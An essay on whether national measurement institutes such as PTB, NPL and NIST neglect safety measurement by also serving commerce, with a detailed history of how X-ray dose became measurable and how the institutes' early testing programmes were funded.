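# What gets measured when a measurement institute serves both commerce and safety

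## What measurement institutes do and why two duties might conflict

A national measurement institute is a state laboratory that keeps a country's measurement standards and links other laboratories' measurements to them. *Metrology in Short* (Morley and Trumpfheller, 2024) counted 97 institutes in the international arrangement under which they accept one another's certificates. The three oldest matter most here. They are Germany's PTB, founded in 1887, Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), founded in 1900, and the American National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), founded in 1901.

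Governments set up these laboratories largely to help industry, but also gave them work that protects the public. According to NPL's (2023) history of its own work, staff at the British institute have tested lorry springs for manufacturers and calibrated radiation protection monitors. An institute's commerce duty is to help industry compete and trade, and its protection duty is to support public safety, health or fair dealing. An institute with both has a double duty.

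Each measurement institute has limited money, staff and equipment, so it has to choose which quantities the country will be able to measure well and which will have to wait. Serving both commerce and safety may tilt that choice towards what firms need. The same issue now arises with AI, because the US government's AI testing centre is part of NIST.

### What an institute makes

Metrology is the science of measurement, including units, instruments and the estimation of error. OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) collects the agreed meanings of the field's terms. The OIML is an intergovernmental body that drafts model regulations for measuring instruments. A measurand is the exact quantity that a measurement is meant to determine. Because steel expands as it warms, the measurand for a steel rod's length needs to specify a temperature, as in "the length of this rod at 20 °C".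 Somebody who measures the rod at 23 °C then has to correct the reading. A loosely defined measurand leaves some uncertainty that no instrument can remove, which metrologists call definitional uncertainty.

An institute's most basic product is a unit that people can use. Until 2019 the kilogram was defined as the mass of one particular piece of platinum-iridium, so if somebody had chipped it, it would still have weighed exactly one kilogram by definition. All seven base units of the International System of Units (SI) are now defined by constants of nature, which avoids this problem. But people can't compare their instruments directly with a constant, so somebody has to realise the unit, which means building an experiment that turns the definition into an actual mass, length or current. One such experiment for the kilogram is the watt balance, whose principle the physicist Bryan Kibble proposed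 at NPL in 1975. The result is a measurement standard, a physical object, device or procedure that fixes the value of a unit or quantity so that people can compare their instruments against it.

That comparison is called calibration, and it has two steps. The laboratory first records what the instrument shows when it measures a known value, along with the uncertainty of both the value and the reading. It then uses that record to convert the instrument's later readings into results. Calibration does not mean adjusting the instrument, though people often use the word that way.

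Chemists usually need a sample they can measure on their instruments, so institutes make reference materials, which are substances whose composition or properties the institute has certified. A laboratory measures the material on its own equipment and checks whether the result agrees with the certified value.

Institutes also develop test methods, which are fixed procedures that let different laboratories measure the same quantity and get comparable results. Mass and length are defined independently of the procedure used to measure them, so a better procedure can replace an old one. Other quantities are defined by the procedure itself. OIML's examples include the Rockwell hardness of a metal and the octane number of petrol. Such numbers only rank things. A steel at 60 on the Rockwell scale is harder than one at 30, but it makes no sense to call it twice as hard. Many safety properties also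 seem to be defined by a procedure. A wall's fire resistance, for example, is always resistance to a specified fire, so whoever writes the procedure also decides what the number measures.

### From a grocery scale to the kilogram

An American supermarket scale shows how these products fit together. NIST's *How Do You Know If Grocery Store Scales Are Accurate?* describes how a state or local inspector tests the scale with weights of 1, 2 and 5 pounds and some smaller ones, up to its full capacity, usually 30 pounds. Moisture and wear change these field weights slightly, so the state or local laboratory periodically compares them with its own working weights. The laboratory calibrates the working weights against reference weights that NIST supplied, and periodically returns the reference weights to NIST for comparison with the national kilogram. Metrologists use the term "traceability" for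 an unbroken chain of comparisons like this one, with the error stated at each step.

Uncertainty grows on the way down. If the errors at each step are independent of one another, they combine as

$$u = \sqrt{u_1^2 + u_2^2 + u_3^2}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that NIST knows its weight to within 0.01 gram, that the state laboratory's comparison contributes 0.03 gram and that the field weight contributes 0.1 gram. The inspector's weight is then uncertain by about 0.105 gram, nearly all of it from the field weight. A better kilogram at NIST would make almost no difference to the shopper. NIST itself describes the 2019 redefinition as having little effect at the consumer level. Such improvements are presumably noticed only by people who work near the limit of what anyone can measure, such as scientists and makers of very precise goods.

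Traceability also doesn't guarantee that a result is correct or certain enough for its purpose, according to a note in OIML's vocabulary. Nor does it show that the right quantity was measured. For example, when a traceable scale weighs a packet of frozen shrimp, the weight can include ice that the customer pays for, so inspectors thaw random packets to check.

### Measuring, regulating and writing things down

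Legal metrology is measurement that the law requires and controls, such as the approval of fuel pumps or breath-alcohol testers. NIST supplies standards, test procedures and training for this work, but it does not fine supermarkets. Each state passes its own law on weights and measures, and state and local officials enforce it. In *The Role of NIST in U.S. Legal Metrology*, Hockert listed one federal exception, the Department of Agriculture's control over grain weighing.

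A regulator sets a limit and the consequences for breaking it, while a measurement institute develops ways to check whether the limit has been broken. These roles overlap somewhat, because NIST also works with state officials and industry groups on model laws that legislatures can adopt, and a test procedure can determine much of what a law means in practice.

The word "standard" causes more trouble because it has two meanings. A measurement standard fixes a value. A written standard is a published document with rules for how to make or test a product, such as the size and thread of a screw. The engineer Vannevar Bush drew the distinction in his foreword to Cochrane's *Measures for Progress* (1966), the official history of the American institute. He thought that setting fundamental standards can go too fast but never too far, whereas industrial standardisation can go too far by freezing a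 product before it has matured. The two kinds still depend on each other. Morley and Trumpfheller estimate that about 60% of written standards refer to measurements. If a committee has no way to measure a hazard, it can still write a rule about it, but the rule has to cover something else, such as the product's design or the training of its users.

### Three institutes and the wording of their duties

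Congress founded the American institute in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards (NBS). It is now part of the Department of Commerce. Congress renamed it NIST in 1988 in the Technology Competitiveness Act, which is also the source of the present statement of its purposes. The section of the statute that contains this statement previously held only one sentence, about the bureau's name.

The statement, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, opens with seven findings. Only the fourth mentions public safety, along with scientific progress and the compatibility of products. Most of the others concern manufacturing, competition in world markets and help for companies. Four purposes follow, and the first gives NIST both duties. NIST is to "augment" its ability to make American firms more competitive while keeping up its "traditional function" as the laboratory that provides the measurements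 on which commerce, technological progress, reliable products and public safety depend. On a plain reading, Congress wanted NIST to expand its work for commerce while continuing its existing duty to protect the public.

NIST's powers are wider than its purposes, so that wording alone can't support much of a conclusion. In an older text of the section listing those powers, which NIST has published, none of the thirteen functions mentions safety, and the first is to assist industry. But the 22 activities that the institute "may" undertake include research into protecting people from radiation, the fire resistance of building materials and the security of information in computers. Congress has also added sections to the same chapter on particular hazards, including fire, structural failures and xylazine, an animal sedative found in street drugs.

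The German institute began as the Physikalisch-Technische Reichsanstalt (PTR), a joint initiative of the industrialist Werner von Siemens and the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. Its successor, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), dates from 1950, has about 2,100 staff and spends roughly €260 million a year. PTB lists its tasks as determining the constants of nature, keeping and passing on the legal units, and "safety technology". It describes its work for industry, technology transfer and legal metrology as a supplement to these. This order is nearly the reverse of the American one, although PTB also belongs to an economics ministry. In a short profile, PTB (2016) divided its business partly by beneficiary, separating metrology for the economy from metrology for society.

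According to NPL's *Our History*, the laboratory was founded to standardise and verify instruments, test materials and determine physical constants. This founding purpose did not specify who should benefit. The Prince of Wales, later George V, did so when he opened the laboratory at Teddington, near London, on 19 March 1902. He understood that the scheme aimed to apply science to everyday industry and commerce, and so bring about "a union between science and commerce". NPL says these words became its "effective, if not formal, objectives". In the longer text of the speech that NPL reprinted in 2023, the prince went on to ask whether the nation was beginning to see what it must do to keep its "commercial supremacy". The press picked up this part of the speech. *Prince of Wales's Address*, a dispatch in a Utah newspaper, reports that he again told England to wake up.

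The passage does not mention safety. In 2023, however, NPL wrote that it remained true to its core mission, and it listed saving lives, protecting the environment and helping citizens feel safe before trade and innovation. The two descriptions can hardly be of the same mission. Statements of purpose are easy to write and follow the taste of the time. They show that the two duties exist side by side, and in the American case that both have the force of law, but they are poor evidence of an institute's daily work. NPL, for example, was testing taximeters five years after a speech that was all about commerce.

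### Three meanings of protection

The taximeters raise a difficulty because "protecting the public" can mean at least three things, and NPL has done all of them. One is physical safety. From 1962 NPL had a particle accelerator whose neutron beams served mainly to calibrate radiation monitors. Another is fair dealing, which was the purpose of the taximeter work, about 10,000 meters a year at the peak, since passengers should pay for the distance they travel. A third is national security. Robert Watson-Watt proposed radar at NPL in 1935, and it gave Britain a chain of coastal stations in time for the war. Defence work lies outside the protection duty as defined above, but officials often use "safety" and "security" for both, so it needs its own label.

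The three differ in who wants the measurement. Buyers and sellers both want fair dealing. If truffles cost $1,000 a pound, a scale that is wrong by a hundredth of a pound costs either the customer or the shopkeeper $10. NIST's *Fair Food Pricing* accordingly lists businesses as well as consumers among those the work protects. Here the commerce duty and the protection duty mostly align. For national security, the customer is the state itself, which has a budget and a clear idea of what it wants.

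Physical safety is the hard case because the person at risk may be a worker, tenant or passer-by who buys nothing from the firm concerned and has never heard of the hazard. An institute could therefore do good work on scales and radar and still neglect safety, and its work on scales would not be evidence against a charge of neglect.

### The argument in four premises

The case for thinking that a double duty does harm runs as follows.

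1. An institute can develop only some of the measures it could develop.
2. It develops those that someone requests with money, law or political weight.
3. Firms request measures more steadily than the people at risk do.
4. A hazard without an accepted measure is harder to regulate, insure against or specify in a contract.

Therefore a double duty leaves some hazards unmeasured.

A hazard is "unmeasured" here if it has no accepted measure, meaning one that different laboratories could use and whose results the parties to a dispute would recognise. Somebody may well have tried to measure it.

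Each institute's capacity is limited. Morley and Trumpfheller report 25,917 registered measurement capabilities in July 2024 across some 250 participating institutes and organisations, an average of about a hundred each. Many institutes cannot realise all the SI base units and rely on standards from abroad. But this reliance also suggests an objection, since a measure that one institute never develops may be available from another.

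A company can pay a measurement institute for a calibration, and the American statute also lets NIST accept research staff, cash and equipment from industry. A legislature can order work, and a public scandal can make it unwise for a director to refuse a request. Scientists at these institutes also start projects that nobody has requested, because they are curious or expect a future need.

A manufacturer that sells by measurement needs its instruments calibrated year after year and knows whom to contact. People at risk are scattered, and many learn of the danger only after it has hurt someone. But regulators, insurers and trade unions may request measurements on their behalf, and may keep doing so long after the accident.

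The last premise concerns what measurements are used for. An inspector needs a measurement to compare with a limit, an insurer needs one to set a price, and the parties to a contract need one to tell whether either has broken it. For World Metrology Day in 2026, EURAMET, the association of European measurement institutes, said that metrology provides the evidence policy makers need for enforceable decisions, though its members have an interest in that view. A sceptic will reply that governments can ban a product, prescribe its design or make its maker liable without measuring the hazard.

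The argument doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. A director who answered every request fairly, in the order it arrived, would produce the same result. But even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the double duty causes this result. They describe any laboratory that works on request, and one with only a protection duty would also be short of money and hear most from whoever asked most often. Blaming the double duty requires showing that requests from firms displace safety work that a separate body would have done.

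## How a hazard becomes measurable: the case of X-ray dose

X-rays injured people for about thirty years before anyone could state a person's dose in a unit that other laboratories would recognise. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered the rays in late 1895, and by 1896 doctors knew they could do harm. The first internationally accepted unit of X-ray quantity, the roentgen, dates from 1928. The American, British and German institutes all worked on measuring it, and the record of who asked for that work is unusually full.

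### Six steps

Getting from a known danger to an accepted measure usually takes six steps. Each step has its own costs and its own set of people who can block it.

| Step | Main cost | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the measurand | Long argument among specialists | Anyone attached to a rival definition |
| Build a reference instrument | Equipment, space and skilled staff | Whoever controls the budget |
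| Estimate its error | Staff time that produces no new service | A director who wants results sooner |
| Compare laboratories | Travel and portable equipment | A laboratory that will not take part |
| Write the test method | Trials on ordinary instruments, committee time | Firms whose products would do badly |
| Set a limit | Evidence about harm, and political effort | Legislators, regulators or the industry |

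The order is logical, and people don't always follow it. Radiologists wrote protection rules for X-rays well before they had a unit of dose.

Sometimes a hazard goes unmeasured only because nobody has finished the work, although existing knowledge would allow it. This was true in 1924 of the X-rays that scattered around examination rooms. The physicist Lauriston Taylor, who ran X-ray work at the US National Bureau of Standards from 1927, wrote the bureau's *X-Ray Measurements and Protection 1913-1964* (1981). It reproduces a letter of March 1924 in which the radiologist Henry Pancoast asked for an apparatus to measure these rays. Two months later William Duane, a physicist at Harvard, suggested a portable electroscope, a simple detector of electric charge. But the bureau had one man working on X-rays and almost no suitable equipment, and Taylor didn't build such an instrument until 1929.

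A hazard can't be measured until someone knows how to define the quantity. In 1926 the president of Stanford University passed along a suggestion that everyone who had been X-rayed should have a record of their exposures. Taylor, writing in 1980, thought that nobody yet knew how to combine doses to different parts of the body at different times into a meaningful total. Some safety properties of AI systems may be in the same position today.

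Somebody may also have measured a hazard without publishing the result, as when a manufacturer tests its own product and keeps the figures private. Better instruments won't help much in such cases, but a disclosure rule might.

### Redness as a unit

Doctors needed a measure of X-ray dose early on because they used X-rays as a treatment. They could give a patient only as much radiation as the skin would tolerate, and reddening, or erythema, showed when they had reached that limit. The "erythema dose" therefore became a working unit.

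In *A Discussion of the Methods Used for Measuring Roentgen-Ray Applied Intensity*, Portmann, of the Cleveland Clinic, explained why the skin's reaction was a bad measure of X-ray dose, comparing it to estimating a mile from a runner's breathing. One definition said the dose should produce a faint reddening or bronzing within ten to twenty days in 80% of patients and no visible effect in "the other 10 per cent", which leaves a tenth of the patients unaccounted for. Another required hair loss from the scalp within three weeks, or a pronounced reddening of the skin of a young blonde within about five to seven days. These two signs marked different doses, since penetrating radiation made hair fall out at about half the intensity that reddened the skin, and the softest rays caused no hair loss at all. The redness also varied with the patient's age and complexion, the part of the body and the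 observer's colour vision.

Early instruments added to the confusion. Inventors used chemicals that changed colour, film that darkened and selenium cells whose electrical resistance fell. In *X-Strahlen, Radiometer und Hauteinheitsdosis*, a history of these devices, Gleßmer-Junike (2015) found that almost every new device came with its own unit, and that units with the same name could mean different things even within Germany. By the mid-1920s French and German specialists both used a unit called R. A committee of the Radiological Society of North America reported in 1926 that one German R equalled 2.25 French R, and that the ratio changed with the wavelength. A German doctor who copied a French treatment of 600 R without converting it would have given the patient more than twice the intended dose.

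Doses also varied within a single hospital. In April 1924 the staff of a Baptist hospital in South Carolina told the bureau that the output of their tubes fluctuated by as much as 40%, which they had discovered from the effects on their patients' skin.

### Counting ions in air

In 1908 Villard had proposed a better measurand, the electric charge that X-rays release in a known volume of air. X-rays knock electrons out of air molecules, producing charged particles called ions, and physicists already knew how to measure charge. Few laboratories used this method before 1920. In 1928 the Second International Congress of Radiology, in Stockholm, adopted a unit based on it, the roentgen. In simplified form, one roentgen is the quantity of X-rays that produces one electrostatic unit of charge, or about two billion pairs of ions, in one cubic centimetre of air at a stated temperature and pressure.

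The instrument that measures this directly is a free-air ionisation chamber. A narrow beam enters a lead-lined box through a round hole and passes between two parallel metal plates without touching either. The rays release fast electrons from the air, and each of these releases many more as it slows down. A high voltage between the plates pulls the positive and negative charges apart, and one plate collects the charge of one sign. Guard plates on either side of the collecting plate keep the electric field straight, so that it gathers ions only from the slice of air opposite. If the hole has area $A$, the collecting plate has length $L$ along the beam and the collected charge is $Q$, the number of roentgens is

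$$X = k\,\frac{Q}{A L}$$

where $k$ corrects for the temperature and pressure of the air and for the rays that the air absorbs on the way. A portable chamber that Taylor built for use in 1931 had a hole about 8 millimetres across and a collecting plate 5 centimetres long, so it sampled about 2.5 cubic centimetres of air. The area depends on the square of the diameter. An error of less than a tenth of a millimetre in the width of the hole would therefore change the answer by about 2%.

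A good chamber has to collect all the charge. If the plates are too close together, fast electrons strike the metal before they finish ionising the air, and the reading is too low. It is also too low if positive and negative ions recombine before they reach the plates. Duane's chamber at Harvard read 10 to 15% low because of its design. At Germany's PTR, the first national laboratory to standardise X-ray measurements, Hermann Behnken used a small chamber filled with compressed air and later realised that recombination had lowered his readings by up to 15%.

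Taylor had a similar experience in Washington. When he arrived in July 1927, his predecessor, who was leaving that week, handed him a brass box of Duane's type and told him to connect it to a voltage supply and a galvanometer. Taylor took it apart, tried the plates in different positions and concluded that the cramped design made the standard uncertain by about 25%. Duane became "somewhat antagonistic" when he learned that the bureau would not use his chamber.

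The congress had specified the unit but not the design of the chamber, and Portmann thought this wise. Leaving the design open probably also made agreement easier, since physicists could accept the roentgen without giving up their own apparatus.

### Paying for the chamber

NBS and NPL had both been measuring radium for doctors since December 1913. Radium then cost about $70,000 a gram, so doctors wanted to know that the seller had delivered the full amount. They also needed to know the amount so they could give a tumour the right dose. A single comparison with the national radium standard served both purposes.

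During the First World War, NBS tested the lead glass that was supposed to shield X-ray operators. Buyers' specifications had required only that the glass be "adequate" or "sufficient", and some samples turned out to be plain window glass. Noah Dorsey, the physicist in charge, had to give up his radium measurements in 1919 because the radium had severely burned his fingers and hands.

Work on X-rays needed more money than this. A powerful new tube, invented by William Coolidge at General Electric, had come into wide use during the war, and military work with it killed or severely injured hundreds of doctors and technicians. Radiologists feared they might have to give up X-rays altogether. In 1924 Pancoast and others from the American Roentgen Ray Society pressed NBS to work on protection, and that May Coolidge wrote to ask the bureau to take it up soon. In June Herbert Hoover, then Secretary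 of Commerce, sent the bureau's director a memorandum on these requests that named General Electric and the Victor X-Ray Corporation alongside medical societies and universities.

The bureau bought some equipment, but it got a regular budget only after a second campaign, which the Radiological Society of North America ran and which was mainly about measuring doses for cancer treatment. The society's committee chairman, Edwin Ernst, asked for $60,000 to $70,000 for the first year, and the programme eventually went ahead on $30,000 a year. Ernst later described a three-minute appointment with the director of the federal budget, who sorted his mail until Ernst told him that he was going to die of cancer. Ernst wrote this account many years afterwards and may have embellished the dialogue.

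Edward Chamberlain, a San Francisco radiologist, gave his colleagues a more ordinary reason for the delay, the government's economy drive. It ruled out new ventures, he said, but the bureau could keep measuring electric light for General Electric and the public because it had done so for years. If he was right, safety work was delayed partly because it was new, and new work for industry would have met the same obstacle.

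### Carrying the chamber to Europe

By 1931 the American, British and German institutes each had a free-air chamber, but nobody knew whether a roentgen in Washington was the same as a roentgen in Berlin. The original American chamber was too large to ship. Taylor strung fine wires around the space between the plates and graded the voltage from one wire to the next, which kept the field straight even with most of the dimensions reduced by a factor of three or four. He took the smaller chamber to Europe by ship and train.

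At NPL the first few readings agreed closely, apparently by luck. When the physicists compared the parts of the two systems the next day, they found several discrepancies. The largest was in the area of the hole in the British chamber, which somebody had simply drilled in lead. After corrections the two standards agreed to about 1%. In Berlin the difference was a little over 0.5%, although Taylor thought the standards were probably accurate to no better than about 1%. France had no national laboratory for this work, and a hospital physician, Iser Solomon, maintained its standard. His unit had a different basis, so the comparison could only produce a conversion factor of about 2.2. Solomon then adopted the free-air chamber as his fundamental standard, and NBS later sent him a copy of the American one.

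Agreement between two instruments doesn't prove that either is right, especially if they work on the same principle. In the early 1950s physicists found that Taylor's portable chamber was satisfactory only up to about 160 kilovolts and read about 2% low at 200, the highest voltage he had designed it for. *Intercomparison of National Roentgen and Gamma Ray Exposure-Dose Standards* describes a later circulation of test chambers among the national laboratories of the same four countries, which showed agreement to within about 0.5%.

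Radium was harder to measure in roentgens because its gamma rays are more penetrating. An open-air chamber for them would have needed to be a cube about 12 feet on a side, so Taylor used compressed air in a steel tank. NPL built an open chamber of about 10 feet. In 1938 five laboratories reported how many roentgens an hour a milligram of radium gives at a distance of one centimetre. Their results ranged from 7.9 to 8.6, a spread of about 9%. NPL's figure was the lowest, and the American one was 8.16.

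These chambers were no use at a bedside, so doctors needed a small instrument. The test method was a way to calibrate it. In the simplest version, a physicist measures a beam with the free-air chamber, replaces the chamber with the doctor's instrument at the same point, and records the reading. After the 1931 comparisons, NBS, NPL, PTR and Solomon's laboratory agreed on general principles for this calibration. By then there was also a market for the instruments, and a meter that the American firm Victoreen brought out in about 1930 remained the country's standard clinical instrument for many years.

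### From a unit to a limit

Protection rules existed before the unit did. The German radiological society issued recommendations in 1913, a British committee followed in 1915, and the American Roentgen Ray Society adopted a version of the British rules in 1922. According to Taylor, radiologists in several countries followed such rules. This weakens the premise that a hazard is harder to regulate without an accepted measure, though nobody could check whether a worker who followed the rules was receiving a safe dose.

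In 1925 the American physicist Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose" for radiation workers. He expressed it in terms of the amount of radiation that would just redden the skin over a specified period, but specialists could not agree on how much ionisation this corresponded to. Two years later every proposed limit for workers was still based on skin reddening.

The roentgen made it possible to state a worker's limit in roentgens a day and check it with a meter, but not to determine what the limit should be. At Taylor's first chamber, the observer sat with his head near the beam. Later measurements put the exposure there at about 0.5 roentgen a day, which Taylor considered acceptable given how much the staff used the chamber. A committee needs evidence connecting roentgens with injury to judge such a figure, and NBS was collecting some in the early 1930s by measuring skin reddening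 under controlled conditions. In April 1933 its staff reported that, because of the Depression, two manufacturers had withdrawn equipment they had lent for this work. The bureau postponed the study until it could buy its own.

Separate international committees handled units and limits. According to a handbook from the National Bureau of Standards (1961), one commission had been responsible for units and measurement since 1925, and worked closely with another on radiological protection. The measurement institutes were involved in both. George Kaye, who was in charge of NPL's X-ray standards, was also secretary of a temporary committee that prepared a permanent international committee on protection for the 1928 congress. He visited Washington in late 1927 to ask for the bureau's support, and showed more interest in protection than in its measurement programme. In August 1931 the League of Nations'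 health organisation also published a report by Wintz (1931), *Protective Measures against Dangers Resulting from the Use of Radium*, which also covered X-rays and ultraviolet light.

These bodies could only make recommendations. Coolidge had argued in 1924 that radiation protection should be under federal control, with NBS as the obvious agent. The bureau's director agreed about federal control, but NBS was not a regulator. The Atomic Energy Commission introduced the first federal controls in the mid-1950s, about a quarter of a century after the unit was established. It acted on the advice of the National Council for Radiation Protection. Government-wide rules followed in 1959.

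### Who wanted the number

The case seems to contradict the premise that firms request measures more steadily than the people at risk do. Radiologists were the people at risk, and they kept asking for measures for years. NBS had first appealed publicly for their societies' help with an X-ray programme in 1918 or 1919. This account may exaggerate the radiologists' part, because Taylor found the early correspondence mainly in the societies' files, and requests from companies may have been lost. But even Hoover's memorandum, which mentioned companies, gave considerable attention to the doctors.

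But radiologists were unusual victims. They had national societies, journals and access to senators, and they bought the equipment that was injuring them. Arthur Erskine, who sat on Ernst's committee, had severe radiation injuries. Patients and people in neighbouring rooms had no comparable organisation and depended on doctors to speak for them, as the Philadelphia radiologist George Pfahler did in 1924 when he warned about stray rays from the new tubes. This case better fits a narrower premise, that institutes hear most from people who are organised and already deal with them, whether those people sell a product or are harmed by it.

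Manufacturers had their own reasons to want a common unit. Doctors who were afraid of X-rays might stop buying tubes, and an accepted unit gave instrument makers something to sell. This is a case of coinciding demand, in which firms and the people at risk ask for the same measure. An institute's double duty does little harm in such a case and may even help, because the same staff and chamber can serve both groups. But the interests did not coincide completely, since the campaign that brought a regular budget was mostly about treating cancer, and the study of skin damage stopped when two firms took their equipment back.

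One case can't establish a general rule, but this one suggests that commerce and protection are likely to want the same measure under these conditions:

- The people at risk also buy or operate the product, so its makers have to listen to them.
- The same quantity determines both the benefit and the harm. A radiologist needed to know the dose in roentgens to treat a tumour and to avoid burning the patient.
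- Firms stand to lose the whole market if users come to regard the product as too dangerous.
- A bad result leads to something that firms can sell, such as a meter or better shielding, and does not force them to withdraw the product.
- No powerful firm or laboratory has so much invested in a rival unit that it can prevent agreement on a common one.

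## Demand: who asked for the first standards and who paid

X-ray dose was only one hazard, and its victims were unusually good at getting attention, so the early programmes of the German, British and American institutes are a broader test of the premises that institutes develop what somebody requests and that firms make requests more steadily than the people at risk. If both premises hold, the first programmes should consist largely of work that manufacturers wanted, with safety work only where somebody paid for it or ordered it.

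### A manufacturer's gift

Four men, including Siemens and Helmholtz, began campaigning for a German institute in 1872 because they wanted better precision instruments. Huebener and Lübbig's history (PTB, 2008) describes how the Prussian Academy of Sciences rejected the plan the following year. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, then took it up because he saw that precise instruments had military uses. Even so, for seven years the Prussian parliament put off paying for a building.

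Siemens made different arguments to the Prussian and imperial governments. In a memorandum of June 1883, quoted in Kind's *Der Genius Loci* (2014), he and Helmholtz asked Prussia to pay for work that private business could not do profitably, because the problems were hard and expensive and promised no immediate return. When Prussia still refused, Siemens wrote to the imperial government in March 1884 and stressed competition between nations, arguing that the first country to open up a new field and build industries on it would have a clear advantage.

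Siemens offered half a million marks in land or money if the empire paid to build and run the institute. The deed he signed in November 1885 covered 19,800 square metres in Charlottenburg, near Berlin. His company made telegraphs and electrical machinery, and the electrical industry badly needed reliable units. The Association of German Engineers complained that the institute would mainly serve his personal interests and that its technical section would work on the wrong questions. The German Society for Mechanics and Optics expressed similar doubts to Bismarck.

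Parliament's finance committee then approved 160,000 marks for the technical section and nothing for the physics section. A newly elected parliament reversed this in March 1887 and granted 700,000 marks for both. According to Huebener and Lübbig, an argument about growing foreign competition in advanced technology helped most in the debate.

The founding therefore supports the premise about money and political weight fairly well, since legislators would at first pay only for the half of the institute that had obvious users. It supports the premise about firms less well, because one very large manufacturer asked for the institute while other engineers and instrument makers objected. Siemens's personal gift accounted for about an eighth of the roughly 4 million marks that the institute's land, buildings and equipment had cost by about 1900.

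Helmholtz became the first president and also directed the physics section, whose staff had no teaching duties and no customers. But even some of their purest research had a practical origin. In a lecture at PTB in 2007, Huebener explained that the institute had needed a dependable standard of radiation to judge the efficiency of lamps, including those for Berlin's streets. Its physicists built a heated cavity for the purpose, and in 1900 Max Planck could explain their measurements only by assuming that light comes in discrete amounts, an idea that helped to start quantum physics.

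### Thermometers by the thousand

The American physicist Henry Carhart worked at the German institute as a guest in late 1899. Carhart (1900), in *The Imperial Physico-Technical Institution in Charlottenburg*, summarised its annual report for that year. The technical section had tested about 24,300 items, of which these were the main kinds:

| Items tested, 1899 | Number |
|---|---|
| Thermometers | 18,777 |
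| Safety rings and plugs | 3,210 |
| Electrical instruments, cells and materials | about 880 |
| Lamps | 481 |
| Thermocouples | 317 |
| Apparatus for testing petroleum | 190 |

Electricity had been one of the main arguments for founding the institute, and from 1898 the institute was also responsible for maintaining the country's electrical units. Yet electrical items made up less than 4% of the total, partly because a count of items doesn't reflect the work each one took. Staff at the American bureau soon had apparatus that let them read 600 clinical thermometers at one temperature in half an hour, whereas a single electrical standard could occupy a physicist for weeks.

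The safety rings and plugs are more surprising. Carhart did not explain them, but they were probably boiler parts designed to melt and give warning when the boiler overheated. The petroleum apparatus presumably included testers that measured the temperature at which lamp oil gives off flammable vapour. If so, about one item in seven involved fires or explosions. An institute that an electrical manufacturer had helped create was testing thousands of safety devices a year. But these devices were also products for sale, so somebody had a commercial reason to send them in.

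Fees brought in about 40,000 marks a year, against spending of 333,604 marks. Carhart estimated that the charge for a calibration covered only about a quarter of its cost. The government considered the rest well spent because the institute's certificates brought German instrument makers more foreign orders. Customers did not cover the programme's costs, but they still influenced it because the subsidy paid for testing whatever instruments they brought in. People with no instrument to test received none of it.

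The technical section was also much larger than the research section. When Carhart's paper was discussed in New York, the chairman, who had just visited Charlottenburg, reported that the technical section had about three times as many employees and spent roughly three times as much. He thought an American institute should begin with calibration because it would "yield results at once".

### Kew and the price of a certificate

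Kew Observatory, on the western edge of London, developed an instrument-testing service in the 1850s, long before Britain had a national measurement institute. Macdonald (2015), in *From King's Instrument Repository to National Physical Laboratory*, found that its customers included London's instrument trade, private individuals and government departments. In its earlier years the observatory had also done leading research on sunspots, the weather and the earth's magnetism. From 1871, when the Royal Society took it over, it concentrated on testing because testing brought in fees.

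The statistician Francis Galton helped introduce the testing of watches and clinical thermometers at Kew Observatory at times when it needed money. Both were good business because makers produced large numbers of similar instruments, staff could test them by a fixed routine, and a Kew certificate helped to sell them. An investigation into a new hazard has none of these advantages. It happens once, nobody knows how long it will take, and there may be no product to certify.

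Fees could still pay for work that protected people. Doctors relied on clinical thermometers to recognise fevers, so makers, doctors and patients all wanted them to be accurate. Makers wanted certificates for their thermometers, and by 1897 Kew had an outbuilding, known as the "clinical house", where staff tested the instruments.

Firms could also influence Kew from the inside. In 1895 its governing committee took up platinum thermometers, which measure temperature by the electrical resistance of a wire and worked up to about 600 °C, so they could measure the freezing points of metals. The committee said in 1897 that the subject was becoming urgent because of "repeated requests" for high-temperature tests. One of its members, William Napier Shaw, was also a director of the Cambridge Scientific Instrument Company, which sold platinum thermometers. Macdonald thinks it quite possible that some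 of the pressure came from Shaw and his company, but has no document proving it. Kew's own staff took the research seriously, and the physicist who carried it out later led NPL's work on heat.

### A small grant with conditions

The physicists who wanted a British counterpart to the German institute found it easier to ask for an extension of Kew than for something new. The Treasury agreed in October 1898, offering £12,000 for buildings and £4,000 a year for five years, on condition that testing pay for itself, as it had at Kew. At the exchange rate of the time, £4,000 was about a quarter of what the German institute cost its government each year. The Royal Society admitted that it had hoped for more. Andrew Noble, an artillery expert, recommended taking the money anyway, hoping that a later chancellor would be more generous once the laboratory had proved useful.

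Under these terms, the new laboratory had to earn fees and impress the Treasury, and both gave it reason to favour work with visible results. The plan for its executive committee also required a balance of industry, engineering and physics among the 23 members. NPL began at Kew in 1900 and moved its main work to Teddington the next year, after residents near Kew objected to new buildings in the park.

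Income from the kind of tests that Kew used to do rose from £3,680 to £4,225 and then £4,645 in three successive years, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament, for 29 April 1907. But Walter Runciman, answering for the Treasury, said that the work was not self-supporting in the way Kew's had been. He added that he did not think the comparison was fair, because the two places did such different work.

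By then private testing firms thought that the laboratory was taking their customers with the help of public money. Herbert Nield, the member for Ealing, said in a parliamentary question that the committee behind the 1898 plan had expressly forbidden such competition (Hansard, 22 March 1907). In April he suggested giving independent consultants, chemists and gas engineers seats on the executive committee. In reply to a similar complaint the year before, the government had said that NPL did chemical analyses only for the government, in a few special cases, or when a physical or mechanical investigation required them (Hansard, 8 May 1906).

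This dispute complicates the idea that firms steadily request measures, since some kept asking the laboratory to measure less. Such pressure might even help safety work, because it pushes an institute towards jobs that private testers can't do at a profit. The German memorandum of 1883 had used such jobs to justify public money. But somebody has to pay for them, and if the Treasury also expects testing to support itself, an institute can be criticised both for earning fees and for not earning enough.

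NPL's larger early projects each had a sponsor with an interest in the result. In 1908 its engineers began applying their studies of wind on bridges and roofs to aircraft, and the government set up an advisory committee on aeronautics the next year. The laboratory's first ship tank, 150 metres long, opened in 1911. According to Grace's Guide's *National Physical Laboratory*, the shipbuilder Alfred Yarrow paid for it. Aircraft and ships can kill people, and their builders want them to be fast and efficient. As in the X-ray case, commercial and safety demand coincided, so it's hard to label either project as purely one or the other.

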